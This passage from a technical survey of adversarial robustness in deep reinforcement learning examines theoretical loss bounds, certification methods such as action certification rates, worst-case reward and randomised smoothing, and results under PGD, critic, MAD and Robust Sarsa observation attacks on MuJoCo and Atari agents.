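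$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s[D(s)].$$

Here $\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the agent's policy under the worst attacker, $A^\pi$ is the ordinary advantage, and $A_{\max}$ is its largest absolute value. Apart from the factor 1/(1 − γ), the first term is RADIAL-PPO's adversarial loss without clipping. This term is low if the attacked agent still tends to choose actions with high advantages. The second term contains the distance that the SA penalty reduces.

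An identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002 shows that the first term would equal the lost return exactly if it were averaged over the states that the attacked agent visits. RADIAL's data come from unattacked play, so the second term is needed to allow for the difference. In the earlier example of a robot on a narrow bridge, the second term allows for an attack at the moment when the robot corrects its balance.

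RADIAL computes the lowest or highest probability of each action separately, so its worst-case probabilities may not add up to 1. This makes the loss more pessimistic, but the bound remains valid.

Which bound is tighter depends on the task. If every action's advantage is between −0.1 and 0.1, the second bound multiplies the distance by 1,980, compared with 20,000 in the first. In the example where one wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, that action has an advantage of −200, and the second bound multiplies the distance by almost 4 million.

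Andam and colleagues also derive a bound for WocaR-RL:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\ \le\ -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi}_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big]+\frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s[D(s)].$$

The worst-case advantage $A^\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ measures how much better an action is than the attacked agent's average, if the attack continues afterwards. This bound is presented as a reason to combine WocaR-RL's objective with the SA penalty, but it adds no information to the SA bound. By the same identity from 2002, the first term is minus the lost return. If *L* is the lost return and *U* is the SA bound, the inequality becomes *L* ≤ −*L* + 2*U*, which simplifies to *L* ≤ *U*. As an estimate of the loss, 2*U* − *L* is never better than *U*, and for a given distance it gets smaller as the true loss gets larger.

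Another of their theorems makes a better case for the combination. It compares a new policy's worst-case return with that of the previous policy $\pi_k$:

$$J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})-J(\pi_k^{\mathrm{wc}})\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big]-c\,\mathbb{E}_s[D(s)]-\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi,\pi_k)\big].$$

The states in these averages come from play under $\pi_k$, and *c* is a constant proportional to the largest worst-case advantage. The advantages are now those of the previous policy, so they stay fixed while the new policy changes. Choosing actions with high worst-case values raises the right-hand side, as long as the new policy is insensitive to perturbations and stays close to the old one. WocaR-RL rewards such actions, and the SA penalty makes the policy less sensitive to perturbations.

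### The penalty weight as a Lagrange multiplier

In SA-PPO, the user has to find the penalty weight κ by trial and error. Andam and colleagues start from a constraint instead. They maximise the ordinary return on condition that an attack costs at most Δ:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}})\le\Delta .$$

Nobody can compute the lost return exactly, so one of the upper bounds, *C*(π), takes its place. A standard way to solve such problems is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, a variable price for breaking the constraint:

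$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(C(\pi)-\Delta)\big].$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it if *C*(π) is above Δ and lowering it if *C*(π) is below. Ordinary SA-PPO corresponds to keeping λ fixed. Andam and colleagues call their methods RaC, short for "robustness as a constraint". RaC-SA uses the SA bound, and RaC-Radial uses the bound with the RADIAL term. Both set Δ to a fraction η of the current return, such as 20%. RaC-Mono instead requires that the worst-case return never fall from one update to the next.

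With this approach, the user chooses a tolerable loss, which is easier to interpret than κ, but the trained agent is not guaranteed to stay within it. The data come from the previous policy $\pi_k$, so each full bound also contains a term for the distance between the old and new policies. The implementation drops this term and relies on PPO's clipping to keep the policies close. Andam and colleagues prove that the new policy can then violate the constraint by at most the dropped term. For RaC-SA, this term is $4R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average distance between the two policies. With γ = 0.99 and rewards within ±1, an average distance of 0.01 allows a violation of 400, twice the largest possible loss.

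Two other changes weaken the link to the theorem. The implementation replaces the largest possible reward or advantage with the largest one in the current batch. It also rescales the constraint's gradient to the same length as the return's gradient before multiplying it by λ. The large constants therefore affect the constraint's weight in the policy update only through λ.

The constraint may also be too strict to satisfy. A discounted return can't exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so with η = 20% and γ = 0.99, RaC-SA requires an average distance of at most 0.001. In the one-joint example, that means a torque shift of about 0.001. If no useful policy is that insensitive, λ keeps rising until it reaches the maximum the user set (between 0.05 and 1 in these experiments), and from then on it is a fixed weight again.

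Andam and colleagues report the agents' returns but not how often the constraint held. On Hopper, a RaC-SA agent trained with η = 20% lost 53% of its ordinary return under the strongest attack they tried. These returns are undiscounted, so the comparison with η is only approximate, but the chosen tolerance clearly did not limit the loss in practice.

### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

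The three-state example shows that the best ordinary policy can be worthless under attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that such cases are rare. They assume that, for every state *s*, all the states in B(*s*), the set of allowed perturbations of *s*, have the same set of optimal actions as *s*. They call this the consistency assumption of policy.

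Under this assumption, they prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy in every state under the worst attack. It takes an action that is optimal for the state it observes, and by assumption that action is also optimal for the true state, so an attack doesn't reduce its return. No other policy can do better, because an attacked policy is still one way of acting in the ordinary MDP, and its return can't exceed that of the ordinary optimal policy.

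The new theorem is consistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues because its assumption fails in their example, where B(S1) contains S2, a state with a different optimal action. The theorem's importance depends on how often the assumption holds.

If the states form a connected space, such as all positions on a road, the assumption can hold everywhere only if the same action is optimal in every state. Any two positions can be joined by a chain of steps shorter than the perturbation budget ε, and under the assumption the optimal action can't change at any of these steps. The assumption therefore fails somewhere on any road where a car sometimes needs to turn.

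The assumption is more plausible if the states fall into groups more than ε apart. This may be true of Atari games. When an object moves, some pixels usually change by much more than one brightness step, so a perturbation of 1/255 probably can't make one real frame look like another. The assumption is less plausible for robot tasks, where observations vary continuously, the perturbation budgets are larger, and the best torque usually changes a little with every change in position. Li and colleagues limit their work to finite sets of actions and leave continuous actions for later work.

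They prove that, if the optimal Q-values are continuous almost everywhere, the assumption can fail only within ε of a state where two actions tie or the Q-values jump. They estimate the volume of these states at around $\varepsilon^d$ for observations with *d* coordinates, which would be negligible for images.

That estimate is right if the ties are isolated points, but they are more likely to form a boundary. On a flat map, the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right" is a line, and the band within ε of it has an area proportional to ε, not ε². In high dimensions, the band can fill most of the space. For example, if the optimal action depended on whether the average brightness of an 84 by 84 image was above one half, about three quarters of all random-noise images would lie within 1/255 of the boundary. Real frames are not random noise, so this example does not show that exceptions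 are common in Atari, but it does show that a boundary with no volume can still affect most states.

Their experimental evidence is indirect. They show attacked frames for which the optimal action appears unchanged. They also train agents on four Atari games with their method, CAR-DQN, and the scores with and without a ten-step PGD attack stay close throughout training. This suggests that high ordinary return and resistance to that attack are compatible in these games, but it does not show that the agents are optimal or that a stronger attack would fail.

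Li and colleagues also suggest why ordinary DQN agents are fragile even if the policy they are meant to learn is robust. Training reduces the average error of the Q-values, but the error can still be large in small regions. Suppose the states are the points between 0 and 1, ε is 0.01, and the network ranks a wrong action first in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each one millionth wide. The agent then acts wrongly in only 0.01% of states, but an attacker can move the observation into one of these intervals from any state. Limiting the largest error can prevent this, because the network must rank the best action first if every Q-value is within δ of its true value and the best action leads by more than 2δ.

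CAR-DQN therefore tries to reduce the largest error. For each stored step, it finds the perturbed observation whose Q-value is furthest from the ordinary training target, and it gives more weight to the steps with the largest errors. A comparison in the CAR-DQN paper suggests that this weighting matters less than training on the worst perturbations. In Road Runner, an agent trained without perturbed observations scored 0 under a PGD attack. Training on the worst perturbation of each observation, with equal weights, raised the score to 36,760, and unequal weights raised it further to 48,230.

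Training may not find a robust optimum even if one exists. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) restricts the attacker to perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged, so a robust optimum exists by definition. The paper proves only that training against the strongest attacker approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the best policy. Its robustly trained agents still lost much of their ordinary return.

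## What can be certified for a trained agent

The theorems on lost return cover every policy, but they are too loose to be useful for most trained agents. After training, anyone with the network's weights can compute bounds on its outputs for the observations that this particular agent meets. These bounds support guarantees that range in strength from a limit on how much one action can change to a lower bound on the return of a whole episode.

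### How far one action can move

Almost any perturbation shifts a robot's torques slightly, so nobody can certify that a continuous action stays the same. Zhang and colleagues instead use convex relaxation to compute a limit *U*(*s*) on the size of the shift:

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \lVert \pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\rVert \ \le\ U(s).$$

In the earlier one-joint example, *U* is 0.2. On five MuJoCo tasks, SA-DDPG agents had limits a few times smaller than those of the comparison agents.

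This guarantee is weak because the reward lost through a shift depends on the robot's dynamics. Certifying the return also requires a bound on how much reward a given change in torque can lose. Zhang and colleagues consider such a bound hard to obtain for anything more complex than InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a single pole.

Errors can also build up. Suppose each shifted torque displaces the robot by at most *d*, and existing displacements grow by 5% per step. After 100 steps, the robot may be as much as about 2,600*d* from its intended position. If displacements shrink by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 10*d*. The same limit on each action may therefore allow the robot to fall in the first case but only wobble slightly in the second.

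### The action certification rate

A DQN agent chooses from a finite list of actions, so one can try to prove that no allowed perturbation of an observation changes its choice. The proof uses the same bounds on differences between Q-values as SA-DQN's penalty, and it succeeds if they show that every other action's Q-value stays below that of the chosen action. The action certification rate is the share of steps at which the proof succeeds.

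Zhang and colleagues measured the rate over 50 episodes per game at ε = 1/255. For SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation, it was 1.000 on Pong and Freeway, 0.984 on Bank Heist and 0.475 on Road Runner.

The rate depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on the agent. SA-DQN agents trained with gradient search instead of bounds had a rate of 0 in all four games, although the Pong agent scored the maximum of 21 under a ten-step PGD attack. Its actions may have been hard to change, but the bounds on its network were too loose to prove it.

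Certification rates from different papers are also hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues measured SA-DQN themselves and got 0.976 on Bank Heist and 0.602 on Road Runner. These differ from the rates originally reported for SA-DQN, possibly because the bounding methods were different.

A high certification rate also doesn't mean that the agent plays well. Oikarinen and colleagues trained an early version of RADIAL-DQN on an upper bound on the ordinary loss. On Freeway, it had a rate of 1.000 but scored 21.75, both without an attack and at every attack strength they tried. The final version had a rate of 0.998 and scored about 33. The early agent had probably learned to ignore most of its input.

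Conversely, the final RADIAL-DQN on Pong had a rate of only 0.894 but lost no points under attack. Many of the action changes that the bounds allowed were probably swaps between Pong's equivalent actions, which RADIAL does not penalise.

### From certified actions to a certified return

If every action in an episode is certified and both the policy and the environment are deterministic, the episode's return is also certified, because each action leads to the same next state with or without an attack. If the environment is random, the same holds when the attacked and unattacked episodes have the same random draws.

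Zhang and colleagues report that their Pong agent meets this condition, which certifies its return for the starting conditions they tested. They caution that the game starts at random and that nobody can check every possible start. A statistical bound is still possible. If all 50 test episodes were independent and fully certified, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all episodes contain an uncertified step. Making the same claim for Freeway would require the unrounded certification rate, because a rate printed as 1.000 could still include one uncertified step in 2,000.

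A certification rate slightly below 1 gives a much weaker guarantee than it seems to. At a rate of 0.98, an episode of 1,000 steps has 20 uncertified steps. Changing the action at one of them may make the certificates for all later steps irrelevant.

If the 20 uncertified steps are scattered at random, the first comes at about step 48 on average. Without further analysis, only the reward collected by then is guaranteed, provided that later rewards can't be negative. If each step were certified independently with probability 0.98, only about two episodes in a billion would be fully certified. For half of all episodes to be fully certified, that probability would have to be about 0.9993. Uncertified steps probably cluster in real episodes, which makes fully certified episodes more common than this, but a certification rate of 0.984 on Bank Heist still guarantees little about SA-DQN's return.

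One way to continue past an uncertified step is to try every action that the attacker might cause there. With *m* possible actions at each of *n* uncertified steps, this requires running $m^n$ episodes. (Zhang and colleagues write $n^m$, evidently by mistake.) Two possible actions at 20 steps give about a million episodes, each of which may lead to further uncertified states.

### Absolute and greedy worst-case reward

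Oikarinen and colleagues turned this search into a measure called absolute worst-case reward (AWC). At each state, the algorithm uses bounds on the Q-values to exclude actions, as WocaR-RL does. It then tries all the remaining actions, repeats the procedure in each resulting state, and returns the lowest total reward of any complete episode.

The remaining actions include every action that a real perturbation can cause. If the policy and the environment are deterministic, AWC is therefore a certified lower bound on the worst-case return. Computing it requires a simulator that can return to earlier states, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially with episode length.

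Greedy worst-case reward (GWC) requires less computation than AWC because it runs only one episode. At each step the agent takes the lowest-rated action that the bounds have not excluded, so the number of computations grows linearly with the number of steps. The AWC search also includes this episode, so GWC is never lower than AWC.

However, GWC is an estimate of the true worst-case return, not a certificate. It can be too low if loose bounds include actions that no perturbation could cause, or too high if the greedy choice misses a worse sequence. For example, suppose an attacker can make a robot stop, with a Q-value of 5, or step onto a narrow bridge, with a Q-value of 6. GWC is computed using the stop because its Q-value is lower, but a real attacker would choose the bridge and perturb the next observation so that the robot falls.

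Oikarinen and colleagues tested the estimate by comparing the two measures on the opening of Freeway, where a chicken earns a point by crossing a road. They checked whether RADIAL-DQN was sure to earn its first point within 80 frames, using 20 episodes for each perturbation budget. At budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, apparently in steps of pixel brightness, GWC and AWC gave the same result in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4, they gave the same result in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too high in the other three. The results match well, but a short opening with one reward leaves little opportunity for the kind of error in the bridge example.

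The table shows their results for full games at ε = 1/255, averaged over 20 runs.

| Game | Agent | Ordinary return | GWC | Action certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.894 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.3 | 0.998 |
| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,196.5 | 0.976 |
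| Bank Heist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 | 0.981 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 0 | 0.602 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 45,770 | 0.994 |

On Road Runner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under a PGD attack but 0 on GWC. AWC can't exceed GWC and the game has no negative scores, so AWC is also 0. SA-DQN's worst-case return could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 44,300. RADIAL-DQN's GWC is slightly above its ordinary return, but the difference is within the sampling error of 20 runs.

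GWC is hardest to interpret for networks that were not trained with bounds. An undefended A3C agent scored 21 on Pong under PGD at 1/255, but its GWC was −21 and its action certification rate was 0. If the bounds exclude no action, GWC is the score of an agent that always plays its lowest-rated action, regardless of what perturbations can do.

Oikarinen and colleagues consider GWC a better indicator than the action certification rate. One argument for this is that GWC measures reward, so it ignores harmless changes of action like those in Pong. Their own argument is weaker. They point to Freeway and Pong, where SA-DQN has the higher certification rate but, they argue, RADIAL-DQN has the higher reward. At 1/255, however, the two agents tie on Pong, and RADIAL-DQN's lead on Freeway is just as large without an attack.

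### Choosing actions by their guaranteed value

An agent can also use output bounds to choose its actions during play. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes one such method, CARRL, which Lütjens, Everett and How published in 2020. Given that the true state is within ε of the observation, the agent computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that region and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

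Suppose one action has a Q-value of 10 on the observation, with bounds [4, 12], and another has a Q-value of 8, with bounds [7, 9]. An ordinary DQN agent takes the first action, while CARRL takes the second because its lower bound is higher. CARRL assumes a known perturbation budget, a finite list of actions and a network that has already learned Q-values. In this example, it guarantees that the network's Q-value for the chosen action on the true state is at least 7.

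This does not guarantee a return of 7, because the Q-value is the network's estimate, which may be wrong and does not account for later perturbations. CARRL needs no retraining, but an ordinary network's bounds are loose, so CARRL may prefer an action because its interval is narrow rather than because the action is safe.

### Adding noise to certify the return

Randomised smoothing certifies the expected return without bounding the network. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before it acts. If an attacker shifts one observation by δ, the distribution of noisy observations also shifts by δ. The formula given for SA-DDPG's noisy actions, with the length of δ in place of *d*, gives the total variation distance between the original and shifted distributions.

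If the length of δ is half of σ, the distance is 0.197. The attacker can then change the probability of any later event by at most about 20 percentage points, however irregular the network is. If the return always lies between 0 and 100, the expected return falls by at most 20.

Real attackers can perturb many observations and adapt to what the agent does. In 2021, Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended the argument to such attackers, with a limit on the total perturbation in an episode. According to Li and colleagues, the proof shows that it is enough to consider an attacker who uses all of the allowed perturbation at the first step. The resulting certificate is a lower bound on the noisy agent's expected return. Computing it requires running many episodes, but no formula for the environment. Because the bound is estimated from samples, it holds with a chosen level of confidence.

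A limit on the whole episode is very different from the limit at each step used in SA-DQN and RADIAL. An attacker who changes each pixel of an 84 by 84 Atari frame by 1/255 makes a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 84/255, or about 0.33. Over 1,000 steps, the total length is about 10.4. To keep the total variation distance below 0.2, σ would have to be about 20, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. With that much noise, the agent could see almost nothing. Smoothing is more practical against an attacker who can make only a few small changes.

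CROP, a framework that Wu and others published in 2022, certifies both actions and returns. According to Li and colleagues, it certifies an action by averaging each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation. These averages change slowly as the observation moves, so the gap between the two highest gives a distance the observation can move without changing the action. To certify the return, CROP can either sample noisy episodes or search through the actions that might change. The search resembles AWC but uses the averaged Q-values, and it gives tighter lower bounds than sampling.

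ReCePS, a later method from 2024, bounds the return directly by considering all distributions over episodes close enough to the unattacked one. It also covers attackers who can change only a limited number of coordinates.

### Certifying a risk-averse objective

An average return can hide occasional disasters. Li and colleagues extend ReCePS to certify a score that penalises variation in the return *X*:

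$$\frac1\beta\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[X],\qquad \beta<0.$$

The approximation holds when β is close to 0. A policy that always returns 50 scores 50. With β = −0.02, a policy that returns 0 or 100 with equal probability scores only about 28, although its average is also 50.

Computing the certificate takes two stages. The first uses a small sample of noisy episodes to choose two numbers that determine how tight the bound is. The second uses a larger sample to estimate the bound, with a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence. A poor choice of the two numbers loosens the certificate but doesn't invalidate it.

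The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. Li and colleagues justify this by noting that an early perturbation affects everything that follows, but an attacker who waits for a critical moment might still do more damage. Their problem definition allows perturbations at every step, and the certificate covers that case only if a reduction like Kumar's also holds for the risk-averse score.

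Li and colleagues tested agents on the simulated tasks Lunar Lander and CartPole and on a machine-maintenance problem. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified lower bounds, even those on the ordinary average return. On Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8.

The maintenance problem suggests why. The agent observes how worn a machine is and decides when to repair it. A risk-averse agent repairs earlier, so it is more likely to order a needed repair even if an attacker makes the machine look less worn than it is. Like the walker who keeps away from the bomb, this agent is safer because it acts differently, not because its network is smoother. However, an agent that is too risk-averse wastes money on needless repairs.

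Some of the certificates may mean little in practice. On Lunar Lander, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the budgets went up to 1. If both use the same units, the total variation distance is already above 0.95 at a budget of 0.2. At larger budgets, the certificate rules out almost no outcomes, so the lower bound can't be far above the worst possible score.

### Following every reachable state

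If the environment's dynamics are known, reachability analysis can prove that an attacked agent won't enter an unsafe state within a given number of steps. The analysis starts with a set that contains all possible initial states. It enlarges this set by the perturbation budget to cover every observation the agent might receive, then bounds the network's actions over all of them. A model of the dynamics then gives a set that contains every possible next state, and the analysis repeats from there. If none of the state sets touches an unsafe region, no attacker within the budget can cause an accident during those steps. If the reward is a known function of state and action, the same sets also give a lower bound on the return.

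The difficulty is keeping the sets small. Suppose a car is within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, its position reading may be wrong by 1 metre, and at each step it moves back by half of its apparent distance from the centre. Let *x* be the true position and *e* the error. The next position is

$$x-\tfrac12(x+e)=\tfrac12x-\tfrac12e,$$

so the car always stays within 1 metre of the centre. Now bound the two terms on the left separately. The position lies in [−1, 1] and the correction also lies in [−1, 1], so their difference lies in [−2, 2]. If there is a wall 2 metres from the centre, this analysis can't rule out a crash after a single step. As in interval bound propagation, the intervals do not record that both terms depend on *x*.

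A barrier certificate is a function of the state with a threshold that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, together with a proof that no step can cross the threshold. It removes the need to follow the sets step by step. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORE-RL* that such formal methods typically require access to the policy's internal structure or constructing a mathematical certificate. A customer who can use a supplier's agent only through an online interface usually can't inspect the policy or construct a certificate.

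These proofs also depend on the model of the dynamics. If the real car brakes more slowly than the modelled one, the proof does not apply to it. Atari games have no simple formula for computing the next frame from the current one, so this approach suits robots and vehicles better than agents trained on pixels.

### Certifying reliability under random noise

GS and colleagues propose certificates based purely on test episodes for agents that only their supplier can inspect. The tester adds random noise to the agent's observations and actions, runs *N* independent episodes, and counts the failures. An episode fails if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Counting both kinds of failure prevents an agent from appearing safe because it ends every episode early.

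The Clopper–Pearson bound gives an upper limit on the true failure probability from the number of failures in *N* episodes. If there are no failures, the limit at confidence 1 − *q* is $1-q^{1/N}$. For example, 45 episodes without a failure certify, with 90% confidence, that the agent fails at most 5% of the time. With one failure, the same certificate takes 77 episodes.

A similar formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a lower bound on the average return. If the return always lies between 0 and 100, then after 100 episodes the bound at 90% confidence is 10.7 below the measured average. Repeating the tests at different noise levels shows where the agent is reliable enough to use. If 25 noise levels are each certified at 90% confidence, two or three of the bounds may be wrong unless the tester adjusts for the number of tests.

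These certificates are valid only if the noise in use has the same distribution as the noise in the tests. An attacker chooses the rare perturbation that does the most damage, which random tests may never include. Zhang and colleagues' undefended Hopper agent lost less than a tenth of its return to random perturbations but more than three quarters to their strongest attack. Testing with that attack instead would certify the failure rate only under that attack.

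### Certified robustness is not security

A certificate at ε = 1/255 covers an attacker who changes no pixel by more than 1/255. An attacker who has broken into the camera feed need not stay within that limit. On Pong, SA-DQN's action certification rate at 1/255 was 1.000, but at 5/255, which the certificate does not cover, a PGD attack reduced its score from 21 to −19.75.

The observation certificates described here cover only pixel changes within the budget. Changing the image's contrast may exceed that budget at many pixels without looking suspicious to a person. The certificates also don't cover an attacker who moves an object in front of the camera, tampers with the motors, corrupts the training data or replaces the agent's software.

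Oikarinen and colleagues do not call RADIAL a "certified defense". They warn that this term and "robustness" may sound very convincing to people outside the field. They stress that RADIAL addresses only norm-bounded perturbations, and that relying on such methods without understanding their limits could cause harm.

The budget has a clearer meaning for accidental errors. If a sensor's maximum error is known, setting ε to that value makes the certificate cover every reading the working sensor can produce. A broken sensor may exceed that maximum, so the system still needs a separate way to detect faults.

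## Results under fixed attacks, and the cost in ordinary return

Few trained agents have a certified return, so most of the evidence on SA-PPO and RADIAL comes from attacking them. If the attacks are weak, the lowest return they produce can be far above the worst case. Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Oikarinen and colleagues (2021) attacked their own agents, perturbing every observation with full access to the networks' weights.

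### How the attacks choose an observation

Against DQN agents, both groups used projected gradient descent (PGD), usually with ten steps. A softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities, and PGD searches for the observation that makes the agent's preferred action least probable. The attack succeeds if the agent takes any other action. If three actions have Q-values of 10, 9.8 and −5, the attack will often switch the agent to the second, which barely reduces its return.

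On robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues used five attacks. The weakest adds random noise. The critic attack, from Pattanaik and colleagues, uses a learned Q-function to look for the observation that triggers the worst action:

$$\min_{\hat s\in B(s)} Q(s,\pi(\hat s)).$$

The true state *s* stays in the first position because the action takes effect in that state. Zhang and colleagues corrected the original version, which computed its gradient as if the robot were in the perturbed state. PPO learns state values but no Q-function, so against PPO the attack looks for the observation with the lowest value V($\hat s$). A low value is a poor guide to which observation will cause a harmful action. Suppose a car is 3 metres from a wall and the attack makes it appear to be 1 metre away, because that position has a low value. The car then steers away from the wall, which does no harm. On Walker2d, the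 critic attack reduced an undefended PPO agent's return of 4,620 by only 30 points.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses SGLD, a noisy gradient search, to find the observation that most changes the policy's action distribution, as measured by KL divergence. It uses neither a value estimate nor the reward. SA-PPO's penalty contains the same KL divergence, so MAD tests an SA-PPO agent on exactly what its training was meant to reduce.

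Robust Sarsa gives the critic attack a better critic. The attacker records the agent's unperturbed play and trains a new Q-network on it with Sarsa, an algorithm that learns the values of the actions a given policy takes. The loss is

$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\ \text{near}\ a_i}\big(Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 .$$

The first sum fits each Q-value to the reward plus the discounted value of the agent's next action. The second penalises the network if a small change in the action greatly changes its Q-value, since the search could otherwise end at an action that the network wrongly rates as very bad. Zhang and colleagues bound this second sum with convex relaxation, which they also use for defence. On Hopper, the attack cut an undefended agent's return to 779 with the penalty and to 2,757 without it.

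Robust Sarsa falls between fixed and trained attacks. The attacker trains a value network for a particular agent, and Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ to find the most damaging one. But the attacker still finds each perturbation by gradient search, using Q-values that estimate return as if the agent will see true observations from the next step on. The attack can therefore find individually harmful actions, but it can't plan a series of perturbations that only do harm together.

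The fifth attack, RS+MAD, minimises a weighted combination of the Robust Sarsa Q-value and the negative of MAD's divergence.

### SA-PPO and SA-DDPG

Each cell gives the ordinary return, then the lowest average return under the five attacks, over 50 episodes. Each PPO cell describes a single agent, while each DDPG cell describes the agent whose result under attack was the median of 11 training runs.

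| Task and budget | Undefended | SA, gradient search (SGLD) | SA, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO, 0.075 | 3,168 / 733 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d, PPO, 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid, PPO, 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| Ant, DDPG, 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 | 2,254 / 1,820 |
| Hopper, DDPG, 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 | 3,128 / 1,202 |
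| InvertedPendulum, DDPG, 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Reacher, DDPG, 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
| Walker2d, DDPG, 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 | 4,540 / 1,986 |

The penalty raised the lowest return on every task, but most of the agents remained vulnerable. The SA-PPO agents still lost 60% or more of their return on Hopper and about half on Walker2d. On Humanoid, however, the agent trained with SGLD kept 92%. Its return varied by about 26 points between ordinary episodes and by about 1,100 under attack, which suggests that the attacked agent usually kept walking normally but occasionally fell early.

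With PPO, SGLD, the solver without guarantees, gave better results under attack than convex relaxation on all three tasks. With DDPG, SGLD was clearly ahead only on Hopper, and convex relaxation was ahead on InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. SGLD may have done better with PPO because it comes close to the true worst case on a small policy network, while convex relaxation penalises a bound well above that worst case and so restricts the policy more than necessary. The looseness of the bound should matter most on Humanoid, which has 376 observation coordinates, and convex relaxation did fall furthest behind there.

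The choice of attack mattered as much as the choice of solver. On Hopper, the SA-PPO agent trained with convex relaxation kept a return of 3,443 under MAD but only 1,236 under Robust Sarsa. The difference was even clearer on InvertedPendulum, where four of the five attacks left the undefended agent at the maximum return of 1,000 and only Robust Sarsa reduced it, to 92. The critic attack cut the SGLD-trained agent's return to 423, so without Robust Sarsa the defence would have appeared to make the agent more vulnerable.

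The search for strong attacks was also incomplete. RS+MAD becomes Robust Sarsa when all the weight is on the Q-value, so a thorough search over the weights should have roughly matched Robust Sarsa on InvertedPendulum. On Humanoid, Sarsa without the robustness penalty cut the undefended agent's return to 716, below the 884 in the main results.

### SA-DQN and RADIAL on Atari

On Atari, convex relaxation generally produced higher scores under attack than training with gradient search (PGD). In Road Runner, under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, SA-DQN scored 44,732 when trained with relaxation and 20,402 when trained with PGD. Relaxation also led to higher scores in Bank Heist (1,232 against 1,006) and Freeway (30.0 against 23.7), and both versions scored the maximum of 21 in Pong. The Atari networks are larger than the robot policies and take thousands of pixels as input, so a short gradient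 search probably misses more of the damaging perturbations during training. When Zhang and colleagues increased the attack to 50 PGD steps, the relaxation-trained agents' scores did not fall further.

Oikarinen and colleagues attacked SA-DQN and their own agents with ten-step PGD at up to five times the training budget of 1/255. The table gives averages over 20 runs and omits the undefended DQN agents, which scored 0 in Freeway and Road Runner, −21 in Pong and about 30 in Bank Heist at 1/255. A3C did not learn Freeway.

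| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| | A3C, undefended | 1,109 | 1,103 | 535 | 115 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 949 | 712 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
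| | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| | A3C, undefended | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.9 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Road Runner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| | A3C, undefended | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

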